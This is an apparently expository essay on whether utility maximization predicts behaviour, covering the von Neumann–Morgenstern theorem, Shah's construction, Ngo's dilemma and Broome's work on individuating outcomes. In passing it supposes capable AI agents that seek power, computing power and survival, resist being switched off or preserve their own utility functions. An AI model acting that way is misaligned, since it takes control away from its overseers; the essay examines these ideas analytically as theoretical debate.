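# Restricting what preferences range over so that utility maximization makes predictions

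## Utility functions, their domains and what it means for them to predict

A utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for the things the agent prefers. An agent maximizes utility if it always takes the option with the highest number or, where chance plays a part, the highest average. Economists describe consumers as maximizing utility, many philosophers treat utility maximization as an account of rational choice, and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it to forecast how very capable machines would behave.

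The definition of a utility function does not specify what the function assigns numbers to. If it can assign them to anything, including the full record of what the agent did, then every possible course of behaviour maximizes some utility function, and calling an agent a utility maximizer predicts nothing about it. The description makes predictions only if we restrict the function. The choice of restriction determines, among other things, whether we should expect a capable agent to seek power.

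### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

An agent prefers A to B, roughly, when it finds A more desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers understand a preference as a judgement that explains the agent's choices, while the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists equates preference with choice. A utility function assigns a number to each *outcome*, which may be the state of the world at one moment, a whole course of events, a basket of goods or an event described in a sentence. The *domain* of an agent's preferences is the set of outcomes they range over.

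A utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is also at least as good as A. In a finite domain, these two conditions are sufficient. The outcomes then form a single ranking, perhaps with ties, and any assignment of numbers that gives better outcomes higher numbers and tied outcomes equal numbers is a utility function.

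Such numbers show only the order of preference. To measure how far apart two outcomes are, decision theorists use lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until they have no preference. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero point and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, but both sets of numbers represent the same preferences.

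This reasoning depends on the assumption that the person values a lottery at its *expected utility*, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. Why should anyone value lotteries that way?

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an expected-utility calculation can reproduce an agent's preferences over lotteries if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of these are completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. (People who insist that they would never risk their lives for ten dollars will still cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.) Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when one mixes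 each of them, in the same proportion, with any third prospect C.

The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes, together with all the lotteries one can build from them. An agent's preferences over those lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* on the outcomes such that, for any two lotteries *L* and *M*,

*L* is at least as good as *M* ⇔ Σ *p*(*o*)·*u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *q*(*o*)·*u*(*o*)

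Here *p*(*o*) and *q*(*o*) are the chances of outcome *o* under *L* and *M*, and each sum runs over the whole domain. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. An agent whose preferences meet the axioms is *VNM-coherent*.

The theorem places no condition on what the outcomes are, so they can be holidays, sums of money or complete histories of the universe. Decision theorists disagree about how much an outcome should include. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the best known after von Neumann and Morgenstern's, wanted an outcome to describe everything that might happen to the person. But Johanna Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that if preferences attach to outcomes, and theorists can split outcomes as finely as they like, the axioms may hardly constrain anyone's actions.

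The theorem establishes only that a utility function can represent the agent's preferences, not that any such quantity guides the agent from within. Some theorists, whom Thoma calls realists, take utility to be a psychological magnitude such as strength of desire. Constructivists take it to be a convenient summary of preferences the agent already has, so telling the agent to maximize utility adds nothing to telling them to act on those preferences. The difference matters for prediction because a realist could in principle find out someone's utilities first and then forecast their choices, while a constructivist has only preferences to go on and needs some reason to think that those shown in past choices will hold in new ones.

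### States, trajectories and policies

Agents mostly act repeatedly, so there are at least two natural choices for what counts as an outcome. A *world-state* is a snapshot of the world at one time. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of world-states over time, including the agent's actions where they matter. The agent acts according to a *policy*, a rule that gives its action in every situation it could face.

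The standard mathematical model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. It is called Markov because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Solving it means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

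*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Richard Ngo, 2019) uses a traveller's round trip between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley to show how much depends on the utility function's domain. Each day the traveller can stay for free or pay 50 dollars to move to another city. The cities are the states. "Always stay" is a policy, and so is "go from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, and from Berkeley to San Francisco". A trajectory is a complete day-by-day itinerary.

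Suppose each city has a fixed utility, measured in dollars, and the value of being in a city is that utility plus the expected value of the best way to continue from there. A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, when staying was free, must value being in San Jose at least $50 more than being in San Francisco. If the traveller then pays $50 to go on to Berkeley and another $50 to return to San Francisco, again when staying was free, they must value being in Berkeley at least $50 more than being in San Jose, and being in San Francisco at least $50 more than being in Berkeley. The value of being in San Francisco would then have to exceed itself by at least $150, so no assignment of values to the cities is consistent with the trip.

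If utility is instead assigned to trajectories, the same trip shows only that the traveller prefers circular itineraries to the others available, which is not incoherent. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherent behaviour he had based on this contrast, though he stood by his general argument. The arithmetic of the example does not depend on those definitions.

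### Empirical content

The *empirical content* of a claim is the possible behaviour that it rules out. A claim that rules out none has none.

Suppose an agent can take either of two envelopes and knows that one holds 10 dollars and the other 20. If it maximizes money, it won't take the 10. If we assume only that it maximizes some utility function, we can't rule out that choice, because it may prefer 10 dollars to 20. Even taking the 10 on Monday and the 20 on Tuesday is consistent with maximizing some utility function, because the agent's preference may depend on the day. Thoma notes that the theory can predict behaviour only if one already knows enough about the agent's preferences, or about its utilities and probabilities.

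The early history of utility theory shows why testable predictions are valuable and how theorists come to give them up. When Pascal and Fermat discussed gambling in 1654, they took money as the quantity to maximize. Nicolas Bernoulli then devised a game now known as the St. Petersburg paradox. Someone throws a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2 dollars if that happens on the first throw, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected winnings (2 × ½, 4 × ¼, 8 × ⅛ and so on), so the total is infinite, and someone who maximizes expected money should pay any finite price to play. Most people would pay only a small sum, which contradicts the theory that people maximize expected money. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently replaced money with utility, partly because an extra dollar seems to be worth less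 to someone who already has many. This change fits the facts, but until somebody specifies how utility depends on money, the theory is consistent both with refusing to play for 20 dollars and with being willing to play for 20 million.

Saying that someone maximizes some utility function still rules out some choices if the domain is fixed. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the early 1950s with a pair of choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Many people choose the certain $2,400 in the first case and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second.

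No utility function on sums of money is consistent with both choices. Playing safe in the first means that *u*(2,400) > 0.33·*u*(2,500) + 0.66·*u*(2,400) + 0.01·*u*(0). Subtracting 0.66·*u*(2,400) from both sides gives 0.34·*u*(2,400) > 0.33·*u*(2,500) + 0.01·*u*(0). Taking the risk in the second gives the opposite inequality, once 0.66·*u*(0) is subtracted from both sides. If each choice expresses a strict preference, there are four possible patterns of behaviour, and three claims about the agent differ in how many they permit.

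| Claim about the agent | Patterns permitted (first choice, second choice) |
|---|---|
| It maximizes expected money | risky, risky |
| It maximizes the expected value of some utility function on sums of money | risky, risky; safe, safe |
| It maximizes the expected value of some utility function on outcomes, however described | all four |

The last row permits everything because "nothing, after turning down a certain 2,400 dollars" may count as a different outcome from plain "nothing", with its own utility. The proviso about strict preference matters because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes maximizes utility whatever it does, so a theory that allows total indifference rules out no behavior on any domain.

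### The coherence argument

In AI, the question arose from an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky set out at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Imagine a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom but pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, ending with the original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better by the diner's own standards. Here, the better strategy is to keep the slice and the penny. He gives similar demonstrations for choices under risk, including Allais's, and holds that a large family of theorems supports the same conclusion, that an agent whose choices fit no utility function throws away something it wants. He argues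 that a sufficiently advanced machine would not waste resources in ways that human observers can spot, so it should look to them at least approximately like a maximizer of expected utility.

Yudkowsky grants that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments and not proofs, and critics deny that any theorem shows every non-maximizer to be open to exploitation. Even if the theorems were as strong as he hopes, the problem of what preferences range over would remain. In another of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and an orange, makes three trades, and finishes with 5 apples and an orange. She has done badly if she wants fruit, but as well as anyone could if she wants to have made those three trades in that order. Yudkowsky builds a domain into each of his examples (pizza slices, fruit, lives saved by a hospital), and the agent's choices are wasteful relative to that domain. The AI researcher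 Rohin Shah generalized the point by noting that, whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks it above every alternative. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), accepts that coherence is therefore consistent with any history of behaviour, and Ngo observes that no coherence theorem requires a utility function to range over world-states instead of trajectories.

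So "capable agents will maximize utility" is a forecast only if we narrow the class of utility functions, and there are three main ways to do this. The first is to limit the domain to states of the world, or to outcomes that are still in the future when the agent acts, so that its past route and the mere fact that it acted in a certain way cannot count. The second is to leave the domain wide but give more weight to simple functions, those with short descriptions. A function that singles out one arbitrary sequence of a million twitches will usually need a very long description. The third is to fix the vocabulary, or *ontology*, used to describe outcomes, and to admit only the distinctions that come naturally in it. Ngo imagines someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Most people would call that inconsistent, although the second outcome includes the memory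 of a refusal and the first does not. They ignore this difference because it seems trivial to them, but the axioms allow an agent to care about it enormously.

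## The construction that fits a utility function to any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah uses the point about unrestricted utility functions to argue against a forecast that readers often draw from arguments like Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky concludes that a very capable agent will look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Readers add the premise that such maximizers are dangerous, and infer that the agent will be dangerous.

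Shah rejects the added premise. In his view the danger comes from agents that are *goal-directed*, meaning roughly that they act so as to bring about some result in the world across varying circumstances, or from agents that explicitly maximize a reward signal. (Nobody has an agreed definition of goal-directedness, and he relies on intuition for it.) AI Impacts condenses his objection into a short argument, which in this report's terms runs:

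1. Whatever an agent does, some utility function makes its behaviour optimal.
2. Some possible behaviour is not goal-directed.
3. So an agent can maximize expected utility without being goal-directed, and coherence does not imply goal-directedness.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A construction supports the first premise and a few examples support the second.

### The construction and its proof

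At each step the agent observes something and then acts. Let *h* be its action-observation history, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far, and let π be its policy, so that π(*h*) is the action it takes after *h*. Define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a run lasts *T* steps and its utility is the sum of *U* over those steps. Each step contributes at most 1, so the utility of a run is at most *T*. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, whatever the environment does, and so is certain to get *T*. An agent that has any chance of departing from π during the run has expected utility below *T*. The policy π is therefore optimal for *U*, and any other optimal policy differs from it only after histories that never occur.

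The proof uses no fact about π except that it picks one action after each history. It also depends on the domain of *U*, which consists of histories that include the agent's own actions. If utility could depend only on the state of the world, and that state contained no record of the actions, we could not define *U*.

### The twitching robot

For the second premise, Shah gives the examples of a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes whichever option is labelled "A", and an agent that acts at random. Suppose the robot's motor jerks left or right once a second for an hour, following a fixed list generated at random beforehand. The construction gives the robot a utility function under which it gets the maximum score of 3,600. But there are 2^3600 possible lists, and each is optimal for its own function. Learning that the robot maximizes one of these functions therefore doesn't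 rule out any list, and we can't write down the right function until we know the list.

This robot differs from one that wants to twitch as much as possible. The second robot would have reason to guard its power supply, repair its motor and stop people from switching it off, and it might be dangerous if it were intelligent enough. The first robot has no such tendencies. If its motor fails after twenty minutes, it does nothing about it, and we can still fit a utility function to its behaviour by choosing one that favours a breakdown at exactly that moment.

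The robot example also shows a gap in the construction. Suppose the run ends when the robot's battery runs out after 1,000 seconds, but the robot can extend the run by 2,600 seconds if it plugs itself in at second 500 instead of jerking. If it follows its list until the battery runs out, it scores 1,000. If it plugs itself in, it loses one point but gains 2,600 from the extra seconds, for a total of 3,599. The robot's actual behaviour is therefore not optimal for *U*.

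The fix is to give a reward of 1 at a step only if the agent has followed π at that step and at every earlier one. With this change, a robot that plugs itself in gets no further reward and ends with 499, while one that keeps twitching still gets 1,000. In general, an agent that first deviates at step *k* ends with *k* − 1, while one that follows π through step *k* has at least *k*. The original version also works if the run has a fixed length, or if it goes on forever and later rewards count for less.

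Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had already used a construction of the repaired kind for nearly the opposite purpose, to show that a reward function can in principle produce any behaviour a user would like. Let *H* be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If *H* is not empty, a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to *H* makes every optimal policy stay within *H*. The proof is easy because the reward can be any function of the history, which is also why "it maximizes some utility function" is useless as a prediction. They added that a learned model of the reward might be unable to represent this function, or might need too much data to learn it.

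If a robot tosses a real coin to choose each jerk, no utility function makes tossing the coin strictly better than every fixed action. The expected utility of a random choice is an average of the utilities of the actions it might select, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. We can call the robot a maximizer only by assigning left and right equal utility, or by waiting until the hour is over and giving the highest utility to the jerks that occurred.

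One objection is that the forecast concerns intelligent machines, and a twitching robot is not intelligent. Shah replies that the robot could contain an accurate model of the world, including knowledge of how to bring about many kinds of results, that has no influence on its motor. If the robot doesn't count as intelligent because intelligence includes the pursuit of goals, then the forecast's conclusion is built into the definition of intelligence. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

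### Why lotteries do not restore the content

Allais's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when the outcomes are sums of money, but the construction satisfies the axioms for any behaviour in a deterministic world. There, a policy leads to a single trajectory, and an observer learns only that the agent took this one and left the others. The construction ranks the actual trajectory first and ties all the rest below it. This ranking is complete and transitive, and the other two axioms, continuity and independence, concern lotteries, which are absent here.

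We should be suspicious of any attempt to derive danger from the theorem alone. If capable machines are dangerous, being able to foresee everything that will happen should not make them safe. But for a machine with such foresight, the axioms require little more than transitivity, which means that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. It is hard to see how one could get from that requirement to a machine that seizes power.

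Bringing chance back changes little as long as trajectories include actions. In Allais's first choice, someone who gambles and loses ends up with the trajectory "turned down a certain 2,400 dollars and got nothing". Nobody can reach that trajectory from the second choice, which offers no certain sum to turn down. The lotteries in the two choices therefore have no prizes in common, and independence constrains a pair of choices only if some prizes recur. To test it, an experimenter would have to offer people a lottery in which one prize is having made a decision they never made. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* makes the related point that the theorem's preferences belong to a single moment and are mostly hypothetical, since only one of the mutually exclusive outcomes ever happens.

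### Knowing what the agent would have done

We sometimes know far more about an agent than one trajectory. If it is a computer program, we can restart it with different inputs and record what it does each time. Some defenders of coherence arguments hold that, once we know the agent's full counterfactual behaviour, calling it a utility maximizer is no longer empty.

As it stands, the objection fails, because the construction already starts from the whole policy, which covers every situation the agent could face. Suppose we start three copies of a travel program from the same state and offer each a different pair of cities. The first chooses San Jose over San Francisco, the second chooses Berkeley over San Jose, and the third chooses San Francisco over Berkeley. If the outcomes are cities, no utility function fits these choices. If the outcomes are complete action-observation histories, *U*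 fits all three, because each history includes the offer the copy observed, so choosing the same city from two different offers produces two different histories.

The experiment is convincing only because we judge Berkeley to be the same outcome whichever city it was offered against. Counterfactual knowledge is useful only with some such rule for counting outcomes as the same, and the axioms do not supply one. (Philosophers discuss this problem as *fine individuation*, the practice of counting outcomes as different because of small differences in context.) We can still use experiments of this kind to learn whether an agent is goal-directed, by blocking its usual route to a result and seeing whether it finds another. But the forecast that Shah argues against is about machines nobody has built yet, and it assumes only that they are intelligent.

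### What the argument does not establish

Shah distinguishes two reasons for expecting goal-directed AI. One is that we can infer goal-directedness from intelligence alone, and the other is that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents. He argues only against the first, which is compatible with thinking that advanced AI will probably have goals and that this will be dangerous. He also expects an agent that contains and maximizes an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple.

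He does insist that familiar arguments for danger need goal-directedness as a premise. Stephen Omohundro's case for *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to favour the same means, such as survival and resources, starts by defining an AI as a system that has goals. The warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic has a similar limit. A function that should give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest is slightly wrong if it also gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, but the worst outcome of maximizing it is that stubbed toe. The warning is plausible for functions that get some important concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, but those are a small and unusual subset of all utility functions.

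Shah's argument does not rely on disputing the theorems themselves, as the essay *there are no coherence theorems* does.

### Replies that fix the outcomes

Most people who defend coherence arguments against Shah accept his construction but deny that it applies to what they meant. On one account, the theorems apply to systems that use limited resources, such as money or energy, and a system prefers X to Y if it uses resources to get from Y to X. If it reaches a state that it could have reached with fewer resources whatever the world was like, it has wasted resources and does not count as a maximizer. In this sense, a bacterium looking for food behaves like a maximizer and a rock does not, and the claim about the bacterium could turn out to be false. Idealized financial markets show how such a claim can fail, since they waste nothing, but we generally cannot represent a whole market as a single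 maximizer of expected utility.

This answer is right about particular systems, whose resources are usually obvious. But it doesn't justify the general forecast, because it adds the assumptions that resources exist, that the agent has no intrinsic preference about how it uses them, and that they can help it get something else it cares about. The last assumption is false for the twitching robot, which doesn't care about anything that resources could help it get.

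Other defenders read the coherence argument as the conditional claim that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it. They say nobody claimed to derive the goals from the mathematics. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the original argument similarly, starting from "whatever things you care about". On this reading, Shah's point is correct and Yudkowsky never denied it. Whether or not Yudkowsky intended this reading, the conditional claim gives us no reason to expect an agent to be goal-directed.

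AI Impacts adds that coherence may still make an agent that already has preferences more goal-directed. A creature might sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuse, with no fixed exchange rate between ten and fifteen. If it becomes more consistent, it will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than come to want one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue balls more effectively. That seems plausible, though AI Impacts leaves open how strong this effect is, and the example assumes a creature that already cares about balls.

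In his reply, Ronny Fernandez asks whether describing a system as a maximizer is the best way to predict it, rather than whether such a description is possible. Suppose you want to send someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. You could send one that prints the robot's jerks, or one that models the entire world and then selects whatever best satisfies a function favouring those jerks. The second program is longer and predicts no better. A chess program, by contrast, is much easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximizer is the best way to predict it, and he expects most such systems to seek things like computing power and survival.

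"Best" here can mean easiest for a given observer or shortest as a program. On the first meaning, the test depends on what the observer knows. Many people find it easiest to think of their laptop as wanting something, though they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. On the second, the answer doesn't depend on the observer, and changing the programming language alters the lengths by at most a fixed amount. But to find out whether a proposed machine will pass, someone has to work out how it would behave, and could then probably check for deception or power-seeking directly.

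### Ngo's dilemma

If coherence is always relative to some set of outcomes, judging an agent's behaviour over time requires choosing a set. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* considers the two obvious candidates. If the outcomes are whole trajectories, no behaviour is incoherent, for the reason Shah gave. If they are world-states, each with a fixed utility, the round trip through three cities is incoherent, but so are some reasonable aims.

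Ngo gives the example of an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read in each of the next thousand years. One cannot tell from a snapshot of the world whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Ngo credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who think it matters to keep promises or act honestly, and not only to produce good results, also seem to care about how events unfold. All these preferences could still be defined over states if the laws of physics are reversible, because the present state of the universe would then in principle contain its whole past. But a preference over states could then encode any preference over trajectories, so restricting preferences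 to states would rule nothing out either.

A traveller who makes a round trip from San Francisco comes back a little older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of the journey, so the final state differs slightly from the initial one. If utility can depend on such details, the trip is consistent with even a utility function over states. To call the trip incoherent, we have to ignore differences that people find unimportant while still allowing for aims that extend over time, and no coherence theorem specifies how to do that. The theorems also don't require an agent to keep the same utility function from one day to the next, although Ngo thinks a highly capable AI would try to preserve its own.

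He concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective but at least does not exclude goals that people have. He does not say why he later doubted his two definitions, but the one in terms of states was already fragile because he had to assume endless time with no discounting of the future, and then stipulate that no state has infinite expected utility. The examples of the thousand-year book and the sunburned traveller do not depend on these assumptions, and a better definition would still have to accommodate both.

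## How finely outcomes may be distinguished

Philosophers face a version of this problem when they ask what rationality requires. Most accept that rational preferences are transitive. But some apparently sensible people have preferences that run in a circle, and the usual defence is that they distinguish outcomes which an observer has treated as the same. If nothing limits that defence, anyone with circular preferences can use it, so requiring transitivity rules out no preferences.

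### Maurice, the polite guest and regret

The standard example comes from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice has to choose a holiday from two options at a time. He would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, since he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.) If A ≻ B means that he prefers A to B, his preferences are

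home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

No utility function on the three holidays fits this circle, yet Maurice has an intelligible reason for each choice. The remedy is to say that "home" covers two outcomes. Let home/Rome be staying home when the alternative was Rome, and home/mountains be staying home when the alternative was mountaineering. Then

home/Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home/mountains,

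which is an ordinary ranking from best to worst. Broome calls this manoeuvre reindividuation, and others call it fine individuation. As Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out, such cases are easy to produce. All it takes is two things the chooser cares about, one of which matters only in some of the comparisons.

The economist Amartya Sen gave a similar example about good manners. Mamou (2018) retells a version of it in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A host lets her guest choose between two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one, so the guest's preferences form a circle. The circle disappears if taking the big apple and leaving the host an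 orange is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving her the small one.

Manners can also reverse a preference without producing a circle. A guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will pick the small slice when the plate holds only a small and a medium one, but will pick the medium slice when there is also a large one. A fixed ranking of slices cannot produce this switch, because adding the large slice would not change how she ranks the other two. Her preferences are *menu-dependent*, meaning that how she ranks two things depends on what else she could have had. We can restore a fixed ranking by splitting the medium slice into two outcomes. She ranks "medium, with a larger one left for someone else" above the small slice and "medium, the largest on the plate" below it.

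In the Allais choices, the extra consideration can be regret. Suppose someone values money dollar for dollar, and let *r* be the value to her of getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400. Getting nothing in any other way is worth 0. In the first choice the gamble is worth

0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 + 0.01*r* = 2,409 + 0.01*r*,

so she prefers the certain $2,400 if *r* is below −900. In the second choice there is no certain sum to turn down, and the riskier option is worth 825 against 816 for the safer one. She therefore makes both of the popular choices if this regret is as bad for her as losing more than 900 dollars, and she violates no axiom.

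### Splitting without limit

Filipović also describes an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He has no account of this except that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, and likes it when the alternative is Renault. Few people would call him rational. But we can split Fiat just as we split home, and his preferences become

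Fiat/Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat/Volkswagen.

The method works for any set of pairwise choices. If someone chooses once from every pair among *n* options, we can replace each option with *n* − 1 outcomes, one for each alternative it can appear against. This gives *n*(*n* − 1) outcomes, each of which appears in exactly one choice. Transitivity constrains choices only if some outcome appears in more than one of them, so it no longer constrains these. Shah's construction has the same effect on behaviour over time, since no two of its histories are the same.

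### Broome's argument

Broome used this result in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and "Can a Humean be moderate?" (1993) to attack a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume, who thought it was not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Humeans hold that no preference is irrational on its own (unless, perhaps, it rests on a false belief). Extreme Humeans hold that no combination of preferences is irrational either, while moderate Humeans think some combinations are, most clearly circular ones. People who think rationality requires only satisfying the axioms of decision theory are usually moderate Humeans, because the axioms concern only how preferences fit together.

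Broome argues that no one can remain a moderate Humean. If a moderate Humean wants to count Maurice as rational and keep transitivity, she has to let him split "home" into more than one outcome. If she lets everyone split outcomes as they please, Herb and everyone else count as rational too, and she has become an extreme Humean. So she must limit the splitting, either by refusing to count certain outcomes as different or by letting people describe outcomes as finely as they like but requiring them to be indifferent between certain pairs. Either way, she has to say that some preference, such as Herb's for Fiat/Renault over Fiat/Volkswagen, is irrational whatever else he prefers, which a Humean denies.

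Broome welcomes such limits. He uses the term *justifier* for a difference between two outcomes that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His principle of individuation is that two outcomes should count as different if and only if a justifier separates them. The corresponding *rational requirement of indifference* is that a person should be indifferent between two outcomes if and only if no justifier separates them.

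The principle and the requirement of indifference have the same effect in practice. If the alternative to Fiat is not a justifier, the principle treats Fiat/Renault and Fiat/Volkswagen as a single outcome, and Herb's preferences are circular again. The requirement of indifference keeps them as two outcomes but requires Herb to rank them equally. He prefers Fiat/Renault to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat/Volkswagen, so ranking Fiat/Renault and Fiat/Volkswagen equally would violate transitivity.

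For Broome, what counts as a justifier depends on what makes an outcome better or worse. If staying home when one could have gone mountaineering really is cowardly, then home/mountains is a worse outcome than home/Rome, and Maurice may distinguish them. It would not be enough for Maurice to think it cowardly.

It is often hard to say whether a given difference is a justifier. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains. Maurice would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one, but not after refusing Rome. If that feeling makes home worse, it's unclear why Herb's hatred of a share does not make the share worse. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why rationality should require him to ignore something he minds. We have to decide whether the value of the outcome has changed, and it is hard to see how to do that without first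 deciding whether Maurice's preference makes sense. According to a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez worries more generally that decision theory can no longer guide action if it is about which outcomes are better rather than which ones people prefer, because people cannot use betterness itself in their practical reasoning.

Broome's principle restores content to the axioms, but an observer who wants to use it for prediction needs a theory of what is good and some reason to think that the person's preferences respect it, which Herb's do not.

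### Asking the agent

James Dreier replied to Broome in 1996 that a Humean can distinguish sensible circular preferences from senseless ones without deciding what is worth preferring. We can ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares how mountaineering relates to that particular alternative. Dreier considers Maurice's preferences irrational if he never noticed that they run in a circle, or noticed and didn't care.

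If he does care, transitivity also requires him to prefer home/Rome to mountaineering, because he prefers home/Rome to Rome and Rome to mountaineering. Maurice can never face that choice, since staying home instead of mountaineering would be home/mountains. But he can imagine staying home without being a coward and ask whether he would like that more than the mountains. Dreier calls this a *non-practical* preference. If Maurice finds that he would still rather be in the mountains, his preferences are intransitive even after the splitting, so transitivity still rules out some preferences.

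However, it excludes only combinations of choices and attitudes. Any pattern of choice among the three holidays is still allowed if the chooser has attitudes that fit it. We may be able to find out what these attitudes are. For instance, if a coin toss decides between home and the mountains, staying home cannot make Maurice a coward, and we can ask which result he hopes for. But his answer is evidence about his hopes, and transitivity alone still predicts nothing about his choices.

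Filipović objects that Herb also passes the test. Someone who hates Fiat shares only when the alternative is Volkswagen shares may well prefer Fiat/Renault to Volkswagen when he imagines the choice. Dreier could answer that Herb then has an aim besides a high return. But this seems to concede the objection, because anyone who cares enough about what the alternatives are will pass the test.

Mamou doubts that the test picks out the right people. In his example, Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more than skiing. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed home, so she stays home when those are her options. Nothing in this story suggests that she would prefer home/Rome to the mountains, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences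 seem just as reasonable. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she happens to prefer home/Rome to the mountains. She passes the test, but that preference doesn't explain why her choices form a circle.

Dreier could reply that for these two women the outcome to split is Rome rather than home. Mauricette's ranking is then Rome/mountains ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome/home, and the test should be whether she prefers Rome/mountains to home. Mamou anticipates a repair like this and thinks it is too demanding, because people would have to check all such imagined preferences before they could claim to be rational.

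Asking the agent is still useful, because the answer can count against a redescription. Adrian Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, imagines Sylvester, who has decided that he would be happier as a rich dentist than as a poet. He then finds himself writing poems, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his patients, and he regrets the money he will not make. Sylvester believes that he is sacrificing his happiness. If we overrule him whenever his behaviour doesn't fit his aims, by saying that his priorities must have changed, then no behaviour could ever count as failing to maximize his utility.

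### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Dreier's imagined comparisons make up a large part of any finely described problem. Maurice's ranking has four outcomes and therefore six pairs, but he could face only three of them as choices. If we also split Rome and mountaineering, there are six outcomes and fifteen pairs, and he could still face only three. With five holidays, all split in this way, there are 20 outcomes and 190 pairs, and he could face ten. Transitivity constrains those ten choices only through his preferences over the other 180 pairs.

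The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs still more, since it assumes preferences over every lottery on the outcomes. One such lottery gives Maurice an even chance of home/Rome and home/mountains. Suppose he must choose between this lottery and a trip to Rome. If he takes the lottery and ends up at home, he has turned down Rome, so he cannot have received the second prize, which is staying home after turning down the mountains. No other alternative to the lottery would make the descriptions of both prizes true.

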